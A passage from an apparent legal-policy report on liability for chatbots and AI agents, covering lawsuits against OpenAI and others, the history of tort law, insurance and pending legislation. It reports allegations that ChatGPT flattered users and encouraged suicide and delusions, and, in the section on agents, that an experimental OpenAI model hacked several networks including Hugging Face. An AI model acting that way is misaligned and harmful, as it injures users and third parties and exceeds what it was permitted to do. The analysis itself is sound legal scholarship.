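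The comparison with a doctor helps the parents distinguish their case from *Winter*. The mushroom book gave every reader the same information, and its publisher knew nothing about any of them, whereas a chatbot can ask a patient about her illness and then tell her what to do. But doctors are not strictly liable for bad results, so if a court fully accepted the comparison, the parents would have to show that the advice fell below a doctor's standard of care. OpenAI would respond that it never claimed to be a doctor.

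In March 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago over legal advice allegedly given by ChatGPT. A woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer and later wanted to reopen it. According to the complaint, ChatGPT reinforced her doubts about her lawyer, and after dismissing the lawyer she used it to write dozens of court filings. Nippon Life claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, abused the legal process and practised law without a licence. It is seeking its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages.

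Even if ChatGPT were a lawyer, an ordinary claim for bad advice would be difficult, because Nippon Life was not its client and lawyers very rarely owe a duty of care to the other side. Nippon Life chose claims that do not need such a duty, but they generally require an improper purpose or an intention to interfere. Such an intention seems hard to show because OpenAI did not know about the settlement.

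*Garcia* is of limited help with these cases. Some characters on the app called themselves therapists, but Conway allowed the deceptive-practices claim to continue because Sewell allegedly believed the characters were real people. She noted that his mother had never alleged that he thought the therapists had licences.

Two businesses have tried and failed to avoid responsibility for what their chatbots told customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misdescribed the rules on bereavement fares, despite the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm has since rejected a medical practice's argument that its chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the two cases as signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements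 like any other text on a company's website. Neither decision binds an English or American court, and both concern false statements to customers, not physical injuries.

### Two jury verdicts on design

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami returned the first large verdict over an automated driving feature. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it with her boyfriend, and badly injuring him. The driver had also been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

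Nobody had to decide whether software was a product, because Autopilot came as part of a car. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using the system on roads it was not meant for and should have warned them better about its limits. The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million and found Tesla 33% at fault, which made Tesla liable for about $43 million of that amount, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

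The punitive award looks vulnerable. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about a driver who died when his Tesla drove under a truck while on Autopilot. The court barred his widow from seeking punitive damages, partly because Tesla had warned drivers to pay attention. The federal jury also applied Florida law, but it heard different evidence. The appeals court did not decide whether Autopilot was defective, and the widow could still pursue her claim for compensation.

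In the second verdict, on March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms and failed to warn of the dangers. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. A New York Times article that the blogger Currier quotes called this "a first ruling of its kind", but jury verdicts do not set legal precedent.

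The jury reached this verdict under ordinary negligence, finding that the platforms' design was unsafe. The judge had ruled in 2023 that strict product liability did not apply to the platforms, though reports often group the verdict with the product liability cases. Plaintiffs who fail to convince a court that a chatbot is a product could likewise try a negligence claim.

The social media companies also invoked Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that protects online services from most liability for publishing what other people write. The plaintiff avoided this defence by suing over features such as endless scrolling. The defence may be less useful to AI developers. A chatbot generates its own replies, so it would be harder to argue that somebody else wrote them, though a court could still accept that argument.

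Google said it would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial and resolved claims by nearly every state. It also agreed to add safety measures for children.

### The states' claims

Two months later, on October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Florida had sued in June, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September. The eight states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the states' complaints.

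The plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it knew of serious dangers. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI answers that it has built protections for young users and will keep improving them.

These suits rely mainly on consumer-protection statutes, which generally let a state act against false advertising without proving that the advertising caused a particular person's injury. Causation is the hardest question in the Raine case. A state could therefore win a large sum without any judge deciding that question, whether ChatGPT is a product, or what OpenAI owed an injured user. Because each state is suing under its own law, a victory in Iowa would not bind a court in Kansas.

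### Whether a higher court has ruled

As of early December 2026, no appeals court in England or the United States appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product, or what care its developer owes to the people it injures. In their request to join the California cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers described "a paucity of appellate authority". A National Law Review article predicts that these questions will reach appeals courts before the end of the decade.

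Higher courts have dealt with older automated systems. Apart from *Banner*, the closest decision is *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), about a formula that New Jersey courts used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the formula after a man whom a court had released allegedly murdered her son. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the formula was not a product under New Jersey's statute because the foundation had not distributed it commercially and because it provided information and guidance, like the mushroom book. But the court marked its opinion as non-precedential, so later judges need not follow it. The first reason also would not help a company that sells a chatbot, since selling it is commercial distribution.

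Lawyers are meanwhile offering courts several comparisons.

| A chatbot is like | Who says so | What would follow | What courts have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car or another machine | Garcia and the families suing OpenAI | Liability for unsafe design and poor warnings | Conway accepted this for the app's features, but not for its ideas |
| A book or video game | Character Technologies | Little or no liability for what it says | Conway left the question open |
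| A doctor, therapist or lawyer | The Raines, the epilepsy patient's parents and Nippon Life | A duty to give competent advice, or penalties for lacking a licence | No appellate ruling |
| An employee | Customers whom a company's chatbot has misled | The company answers for what the chatbot says | Courts in Canada and Germany held the company responsible, but treated the chatbot more like a web page |

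Courts may find the first two comparisons as hard to separate as New York's judges found poison and wagons. Conway counted the characters' human mannerisms as design, but a mannerism such as saying "Uhm" also consists of words. The OpenAI plaintiffs make a similar complaint about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. Developers can increase or reduce it through training, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot writes.

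If courts treat such habits as design, plaintiffs could recast almost any complaint about a chatbot's words as a complaint about its training. The exception for dangerous goods expanded in much the same way, until it covered a coffee urn. Treating the habits as expression, however, may limit product liability to little more than age checks and reporting buttons. Courts would probably do better to ask whether the plaintiff objects to a general tendency that the developer could have changed or to a particular idea. This test would still leave hard cases, such as a model whose developer trained it to express a political opinion.

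### Agents that act on strangers

Nearly all these suits concern conversations that allegedly led a person to do something, but an AI agent can injure a stranger without persuading anyone. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) describes how fifteen states demanded an explanation in August. The October complaints also mention the attack, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested its agents. OpenAI says it is reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing else close to the July incident.

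The existing chatbot cases would offer only partial guidance to a court deciding what OpenAI owes a company whose computers its model has damaged, which the states are not asking a court to decide. Conway based the duty in *Garcia* on the decision to release an app to the public, whereas OpenAI was still testing this model. Product liability also fits poorly, because a developer that has not sold or distributed a model has not put a product on the market.

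In other respects the victim would have a simpler case than the Raines. OpenAI could hardly call breaking into a computer protected speech, and it could not blame a user's state of mind. The dispute would probably be about whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain the model. The victim could also claim strict liability, arguing that testing such a model is abnormally dangerous.

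## When statutes and insurance replaced judge-made law

The parents suing OpenAI over their children's suicides would have had no claim at common law. In *Baker v. Bolton* (1808), a stagecoach overturned and a passenger died about a month later. Lord Ellenborough let her husband recover damages for losing her company during that month but not after her death, because a death gave nobody else a right to sue. Under this rule, a railway owed damages for carelessly crippling a passenger but not for killing him. Parliament changed the rule with the Fatal Accidents Act of 1846, and New York passed a similar statute the following year. The parents' suits depend on modern versions of these statutes.

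Legislatures kept intervening as railways, factories and cars spread. They eventually took most workplace accidents away from the ordinary courts, and some tried to do the same with car accidents.

### Safety laws and workers' compensation

Some statutes required safer equipment. In June 1889 part of a stalled excursion train rolled back down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit the train behind, killing about eighty people. That summer Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to require automatic brakes on passenger trains. In 1893 Congress required American railways to fit automatic couplers, because brakemen were being maimed and killed while coupling cars by hand. A judge could award damages for a crushed hand, but he could hardly have made every railway fit matching couplers, which are of little use unless the next car has one too. The statute also changed tort law, so that knowing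 of the danger no longer barred a claim by a worker hurt by a car without the required equipment.

Other statutes cut back the fellow-servant rule. A British Act of 1880 made employers liable for the carelessness of certain employees, including anyone in charge of railway signals or points. But a court soon held that employers could have workers sign away their rights under the Act, and a worker who kept those rights still had to show that somebody had been careless.

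The Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 removed the need to prove fault on British railways and in factories, mines and some other dangerous workplaces. An injured worker received up to half his wages, capped at £1 a week, and the family of a worker who died received at most £300. A worker who thought he could prove fault could sue instead, an option that American statutes generally took away.

Ranney describes New York's 1910 workers' compensation law as the first in the United States and the result of a thirty-year campaign. Reformers had gathered statistics on industrial accidents, and Crystal Eastman's *Work Accidents and the Law* (1910) described their effects on workers' families. In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911), New York's highest court struck the law down, holding that making employers pay when they had done nothing wrong took their property without due process of law. Courts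 in Massachusetts, Washington and Wisconsin soon upheld similar statutes, and New York amended its constitution in 1913 to override the decision. Forty-three states adopted compensation laws between 1911 and 1921, according to Gifford.

Many employers supported these laws because they expected the fellow-servant rule to collapse and feared that juries would then award workers full damages. Under the new system, officials decided claims without a jury, workers did not have to prove fault, and employers paid limited sums for lost wages and nothing for pain and suffering.

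The table illustrates the exchange with invented figures for a hundred workers whose injuries a jury would value at $1,000 each. Only twenty could prove negligence. The administrative costs roughly match the estimates Gifford cites of about half of all spending in tort and 15–20% in workers' compensation.

| | Negligence | Workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who receive something | 20 | 100 |
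| Employers' total bill | $20,000 | $37,500 |
| Lawyers and administration | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| Amount that reaches workers | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Average per successful worker | $500 | $300 |

The twenty workers with good cases lose $200 each, and the other eighty gain $300. Employers pay nearly twice as much in total but never face a ruinous verdict. In practice, American workers were filing more than 350,000 claims a year by 1917, and employers' total costs also rose even though the average payment fell.

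### Compulsory insurance and no-fault for cars

An employer could pay an injured employee, but a driver who hit a pedestrian might have no money. In 1929, only 27% of registered American cars had liability insurance. A committee of judges, lawyers and law professors reported to Columbia University in 1932 that people permanently disabled by a car received nothing in 79% of cases if the car was uninsured, compared with 4% if it was insured.

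By 1935 twenty-nine states had passed financial-responsibility laws, which required car owners to buy insurance or show that they could pay for any harm they caused. Britain had made insurance compulsory in 1930, and forty-nine American states now require it. Lawyers had once thought liability insurance improper, but in 1937 the highest court of Massachusetts said the purpose of such insurance was to compensate injured people.

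The Columbia committee wanted to go further and have an agency like those that ran workers' compensation pay limited sums to everyone injured by a car, without proof of fault. No state passed a no-fault law for cars until after 1965, when the law professors Robert Keeton and Jeffrey O'Connell published a plan that kept part of the tort system. Each owner would buy insurance that covered, up to a modest limit and regardless of fault, the medical bills and lost wages of people in the car and any pedestrian it hit. Only people with serious injuries could sue for pain and suffering.

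More than two dozen states had some kind of no-fault law by 1976. Gifford found in 2018 that no state had passed one since and that several had repealed theirs. Supporters had promised cheaper insurance, but premiums were higher than predicted, mainly because people in no-fault states claimed for more medical care.

The rules on when a victim could sue made this worse. If a state allows a lawsuit once medical bills pass $2,000, a driver with $1,800 of bills has a reason to see a chiropractor a few more times. No-fault insurance also usually paid before health insurance did. Lawyers who made their living from car accidents fought the laws as well. Part of the extra cost brought benefits, since more victims received money and received it sooner. In Britain, a royal commission recommended a no-fault scheme for road accidents in 1978, but no government adopted it.

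### How insurers settle

Even where negligence remained the law, insurers started to pay many claims without establishing exactly who had been careless. In a 1970 study, H. Laurence Ross found that claims adjusters mostly asked whether either driver had broken a traffic law. A claimant with provable losses usually got something, and almost always at least her medical bills. A common rule of thumb was to pay three times those bills.

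Under that formula, a cyclist with $4,000 of medical bills would receive $12,000. If her bills were $50,000, the formula would give her $150,000. But if the driver's policy covered only $25,000, she would probably have to accept that amount, because few drivers have much else to pay with. Some law firms handle so many claims that they settle weak and strong ones together as a package.

Routine insurance settlements resemble workers' compensation, with quick payments, standard amounts and a limit. But an insurer could refuse to pay a weak claim, and pays because fighting it would cost more. Routine settlement also depends on a regular flow of similar accidents, from which both sides learn how much to expect for an injury such as a broken leg. Nobody has a comparable figure for a suicide that followed months of conversation with a chatbot.

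### Four factors that decide the rule

Gifford uses this history to explain why a new technology comes to be governed by negligence, strict liability or no-fault compensation. He considers how often the technology injures people, how badly, how hard it is for victims to prove their claims, and how useful the technology is to society.

| Episode | What mattered most, according to Gifford | Result |
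|---|---|---|
| Railways, mid-nineteenth century | Usefulness, and the size of the companies' potential liability | Negligence |
| Workplaces, 1910s | Many injuries, difficult proof, and employers' fear of juries | No-fault with limited payments |
| Cars | A large number of mostly modest claims that cost a lot to prove | No-fault in some states, routine settlement in others |
| Products, 1960s and 1970s | Difficulty of proving what went wrong in a distant factory | Strict liability |
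| Products, from the 1980s | Fear of losing useful products | Something close to negligence for designs and warnings |

When fault is hard to prove, lawmakers have a reason to stop requiring proof of it, which favours victims. If claims are also small, a no-fault scheme makes more sense than litigation. A technology's usefulness favours defendants, because it supports either a negligence rule or a limit on damages. Frequent and severe injuries can favour either side, because they increase both the number of people who need help and the amount that defendants owe.

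That ambiguity makes the model better at explaining past changes than predicting new ones. Railways and factories both injured many people badly, made proof difficult, and seemed very useful. Yet judges chose negligence for the first railway accidents, and legislators chose no-fault for workplaces about sixty years later. Gifford accepts that weighing the factors is a political choice. The outcome also depends on who is choosing, because a court can impose strict liability but cannot set up a fund with fixed payments.

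For self-driving cars, Gifford predicts a no-fault scheme or some form of collective strict liability. He expects crashes to become much rarer, but more severe because the cars will travel faster and closer together. An injured person might have to work out whether the fault lay with one of several cars, a software supplier or the equipment that coordinated the traffic. Gifford would have car manufacturers and the operators of that equipment pay into a common fund, so victims would not have to identify who caused the crash. He thinks Congress would have to create the fund, since a manufacturer would otherwise still face full damages in states that had not adopted one.

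A common fund would weaken the incentive to build safer cars, although legislators could reduce this by charging each company according to its crash record. The prediction also depends on proof being difficult, and Gifford acknowledges that recorders in the cars could make it much easier. If they do, legislators will have less reason to abandon ordinary claims.

### Applying the model to chatbots and agents

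The factors conflict for chatbots. We can tell little from the few dozen lawsuits over suicide and violence about how often a chatbot contributes to a death. The alleged injuries are as severe as any in tort law. The developer may have a complete record of the conversation, but proof is still difficult because the record may not show whether the person would have died without the chatbot. These considerations suggest strict liability, but the number of people who find chatbots useful favors negligence.

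No-fault compensation would be hard to apply to suicides among chatbot users. Officials who run such a scheme need an event they can recognise without a trial, such as an accident at work. Chatbot use before a suicide is not enough, because some users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. At a rate of nine per 100,000 people a year, roughly the world average, a billion users would include about 90,000 such deaths annually. A fund that paid all those families would be a kind of life insurance, while one that investigated each death would face the same dispute about causation as a court.

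Some accidents involving agents are better suited to a no-fault scheme. If the pharmacy agent issues a tenfold overdose, the prescription shows what happened, and a fund could pay any patient harmed by taking it. Congress created a similar scheme for vaccines in 1986, with a list of injuries and the time within which each must appear. Small losses, such as a flight an agent booked for the wrong day, might also suit a no-fault scheme, because proving fault would cost more than the ticket.

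The model does not yield a clear rule for an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. The severity of the harm and the difficulty of proof favour strict liability, but the damages could bankrupt a useful company, which Gifford would count as a reason to limit what it owes. Nobody knows how often such attacks will happen, so legislators would have to choose a rule without the kind of accident figures on which the compensation laws were based.

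### A scheme for cars that may never exist

The tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin have worked out a manufacturers' fund in more detail. According to Ellen Bublick's Jotwell review of their article, they would keep the present rules until highly automated vehicles made up 25% of all vehicles. After that, manufacturers would pay for every bodily injury arising from the operation of these vehicles, whether or not there was a defect. A levy on manufacturers would fund the scheme, which would limit damages. Because the scheme could make the safer cars more expensive, Abraham and Rabin suggest a government subsidy.

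Bublick points out that ice and badly designed junctions will still contribute to accidents involving automated cars. Anyone who wants manufacturers to pay for those accidents has to explain why makers of other products should not also pay when bad weather contributes to an injury.

In *Commuting to Mars*, Calo objects that nobody knows what the technology will look like. In the 1990s the US Department of Transportation expected intelligent roads to guide cars along virtual rails, and a 1997 demonstration in California attracted enormous publicity. Engineers instead developed cars that navigate using sensors, so a law based on the earlier design would have had limited use. Abraham and Rabin assume that many people will still own and insure their cars, but Calo expects technology companies or cities to run large fleets.

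A change of ownership would not necessarily ruin the scheme, because the manufacturer would pay no matter who owned the car. It would be harder to decide who the manufacturer was when one company built the car and another added the system that drove it. Calo's objection is more persuasive against the plan to replace state law nationwide. Workers' compensation developed state by state, so legislators could learn from one another's mistakes. A single federal scheme would prevent that, and Congress might be slow to correct its flaws.

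Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018 is less ambitious. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim without proof of fault, even if nobody has yet worked out which company was responsible. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

### Europe's new product law

The European Union has legislated for software more broadly. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

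Claimants still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer can usually still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for unpredictable AI systems. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a lost job or a rejected loan.

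In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a developer's carelessness had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Neither measure changes English law, since Britain has left the EU. English courts still apply the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament wrote with physical goods in mind.

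### Bills in Congress

American bills take different approaches to AI liability, and Congress appears to have enacted none of them by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says the claims allowed under the Act would include defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Plaintiffs would no longer have to argue that a chatbot is a product, but they would still have to show that something was wrong with its design or warnings.

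Senator Cynthia Lummis has proposed a bill that would protect AI developers from liability when professionals such as doctors use their tools. NBC News reports that the protection would not apply when a developer acts recklessly. Like the rule about the pharmacist's approval, the bill could leave the blame with a professional who had no realistic chance to check the output.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gave the debate more urgency. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order against further intrusions, not damages. At a Senate hearing the next day, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law's flexibility but encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. He warned that criminal hacking laws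 often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent. Most of the Republicans present were more worried about falling behind China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack computers and failed to take reasonable precautions. Someone who used an agent knowing that it would recklessly cause such damage would also be liable. The rule for developers is essentially negligence, so a hacked company would still have to show which safeguard was missing.

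A week later, Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

### Whether federal law will displace state claims

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot abolish a state's tort law, but Congress can override it. The bipartisan Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would impose a three-year block on state laws governing how companies develop models. Common-law claims, including product liability, would continue, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The expiry date partly answers the kind of objection Calo made to the scheme for cars, because Congress would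 have to reconsider the law after seeing how the technology developed.

Even a statute that expressly preserves common-law claims may not save all of them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued Honda because her car had no airbag. Under the federal car-safety statute, meeting a federal standard did not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability. The US Supreme Court still rejected her claim by five votes to four, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. If federal officials approved several ways of making an AI model safe, a developer could similarly argue that a jury must not hold it liable for choosing one of them.

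Senators were discussing a different approach in September 2026, a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). A duty that only the government can enforce does not compensate anyone, as the English case about the truck's loose wheel showed, but the owner of the damaged vehicle in that case could still claim in negligence. If Congress created such a duty and also displaced state tort claims, an injured person might have no claim at all.

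### Insurers start to exclude AI

Most businesses rely on insurance to pay for the harm they cause, and insurers have begun to limit cover for AI. Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies for American insurers, wrote optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted broader exclusions for some kinds of policy. Other insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, sell separate cover for AI failures.

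A large developer could pay most judgments itself, but a small clinic that used an AI agent to schedule operations might not be able to. If the clinic's insurance excluded AI, a patient harmed by the agent could win in court but collect very little, like many victims of uninsured drivers in 1929. Legislators could make AI insurance compulsory, as they did for cars. Insurers would then have to price it, which was easier for cars because insurers already had data on thousands of crashes.

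## How long each change took

New York took two years to amend its constitution and override the court decision against its workers' compensation law. In England, contributory negligence barred careless plaintiffs from recovering damages for 136 years, from 1809 to 1945. Comparing such changes requires a defined start and end point for each.

The table uses four dates: the year the public began to use a technology, the year of the first reported appellate decision on the kind of harm in question, the year by which most jurisdictions (states or countries with their own courts) had accepted a rule, and the year a statute replaced that rule. The lag is the time from first public use to an accepted rule. "About" marks a date that is a matter of judgement.

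| Harm | First public use | First appellate decision | Rule accepted by most | Lag | Replaced by statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway passengers (England) | 1830 | 1844 | 1869: reasonable care, with no guarantee against hidden defects | 39 years | No |
| Railway workers (US) | 1830 | 1841 | About 1860: no claim for a fellow worker's carelessness | About 30 years | 1908, for interstate railways |
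| Motorists at railway crossings (US) | 1895 | 1909 | About 1934: usually a question for the jury | About 39 years | No |
| People injured by motorists (US) | 1895 | 1905 | About 1910: negligence | About 15 years | Partly, in more than two dozen states by 1976 |
| Defective cars (US) | 1895 | 1915 | About 1945: the maker owes strangers a duty of care | About 50 years | No |
| Aircraft accidents (US) | 1914 | 1932 | About 1960: a crash can be evidence of carelessness | About 46 years | No |
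| Chatbots (England and US) | 2022 | Apparently none by early December 2026 | None | Four years so far | No |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. England has one court system, so *Readhead* could settle the passenger rule there in 1869, but no single decision could do that for the American states. The date for crossings is the weakest because *Pokora* didn't bind state courts, and Pennsylvania had been enforcing its own rule for sixty years. There may also be earlier appellate decisions, particularly on railways.

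The lags also depend on the starting points. Americans were crossing railways in wagons long before they did so in trucks, so a count from 1830 would make the lag for crossings 104 years. The count for aircraft starts in 1914 with the first scheduled American airline, which lasted only a few months. Starting in the mid-1920s would shorten that lag by about a decade. For chatbots, the table starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although people had used simpler chatbots for decades.

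Even with these doubts, the lag for motorists stands out as short, because courts already had a rule for careless coachmen and applied it to drivers. The passenger rule is also older than it looks, because judges had required care of coach owners in the 1790s. Until 1869, however, they had not settled who should bear the loss from a defect that nobody could have found. The lag was longest for defective cars, where judges had to abandon an existing rule.

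### Seven years and seventy-four

The US Supreme Court ruled in 1927 that motorists at railway crossings should get out and look for trains if necessary, and it abandoned that rule seven years later. New York's highest court decided *MacPherson* 74 years after *Winterbottom*.

The difference arose partly because the same court decided both crossing cases and could correct itself. *Winterbottom* was an English decision that American courts had adopted state by state, so each state had to drop it separately. In England, the House of Lords did not allow a claim like MacPherson's until 1932, ninety years after *Winterbottom*.

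*Goodman* also left later plaintiffs more room to argue than the privity rule did. A driver's widow could still sue the railway and argue that her husband's crossing was different from Nathan Goodman's. Under the privity rule, someone who had no contract with the defendant usually lost before anyone heard evidence about the product. Lawyers therefore had little reason to take such cases, which probably gave judges fewer chances to reconsider the rule. The exceptions for poison and scaffolds may also have prolonged it, because they let some of the most sympathetic plaintiffs win without challenging the rule.

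The Supreme Court also had a smaller change to make. *Pokora* left the result in *Goodman* in place, whereas *MacPherson* exposed manufacturers to claims from people they had never dealt with.

But a court could abandon even the privity rule quickly once another court had done so. The federal appeals court that rejected the Cadillac claim in 1915 reversed itself in 1919, three years after *MacPherson*. A ready-made text also helped. The Restatement's wording on strict liability for products was available from 1965, and the rule reached virtually every state about twenty years after *Greenman*, whereas the *MacPherson* rule took fifty years to reach Mississippi.

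Legislatures could move even faster. Forty-three states adopted workers' compensation between 1911 and 1921. Those dates slightly understate how long the change took, since reformers had gathered accident statistics and campaigned for years before New York passed its first compensation law in 1910.

### What filled the years

Part of the time passed before there were enough cars to cause much litigation. Cars reached the American public in 1895, and Connecticut passed the first state motor vehicle law in 1901. Pearl reports that 255 American companies were making cars by 1908, and by 1912 New York had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages. Ownership spread more slowly across the country, reaching half of American households by the end of the 1920s, according to Gifford.

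Lawsuits increased later than accidents did. Abraham and White, whom Gifford quotes, found that injury claims did not begin to surge until one or two decades after railways and streetcars came to dominate city transport. They attribute part of the delay to a rule that barred the parties to a lawsuit from testifying, which thirty-one states had repealed by the 1880s. In the same decade, insurers began selling liability insurance to employers, which gave victims a better chance of being paid.

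Lawyers then went looking for the victims. The number of lawyers in New York City rose by 49% during the 1890s, and some firms employed "runners" who hurried to accidents to sign up the injured. Others paid ambulance drivers and hospital staff for victims' names. Litigation kept growing even after workers' compensation removed most workplace accidents from the courts. White attributes this growth partly to lawyers who found the work profitable and partly to the new suits over defective products.

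These early delays have shrunk because plaintiffs can now testify, contingent fees are ordinary, and large AI companies can pay damages. The first appellate decision about a motorist came ten years after the car appeared. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 and the Raines sued OpenAI in August 2025, both less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

Courts could decide a case quickly once a suit began. The barrel hit Joseph Byrne in July 1863, and he won his appeal before the end of the year. Others waited much longer from accident to final ruling: Winterbottom about two years, Donoghue four, MacPherson six and Felicia George nineteen.

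MacPherson's own suit therefore took up only about six of the 74 years between *Winterbottom* and *MacPherson*. More judges in 1900 would have done little to shorten the rest, because the change still needed a plaintiff with a suitable accident and a court willing to depart from the old rule.

### How long a case takes now

In the mid-2020s, an American federal civil case that went to trial typically got there about three years after filing. A federal appeal took most of another year. State courts vary widely. In England, a county court claim too large for the small-claims procedure took about a year and a half to reach trial. These are rounded figures for ordinary cases, and a dispute over a complicated machine can take much longer. The jury in *Benavides* gave its verdict more than six years after the 2019 crash, and the trial judge refused Tesla's request to overturn it six months later.

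How soon a higher court can rule also depends on whether the trial judge dismisses the case. A plaintiff whose whole case is dismissed can normally appeal at once, but a defendant who fails to get a case dismissed usually has to wait until it ends. Conway, for example, refused Character Technologies permission for an early appeal. The quickest appellate rulings on AI are therefore likely to come from cases that plaintiffs lost at the start.

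### How fast the models change

Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests a similar pace at OpenAI. It added results for five OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and April 2026, an average of one every two months. These are the dates METR published its results, not the models' release dates, and METR skips some models.

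A new version number is a poor guide to how much has changed. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. METR gives each model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

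*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Cotra, Opus 4.5 reached about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve. The twelve-hour figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. At the low end of that interval, Opus 4.6 would be barely better than Opus 4.5.

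By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above sixteen hours were unreliable. Its November assessment is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR also studied Anthropic that month and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

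The growth rate is better established than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal progress, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Moving from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

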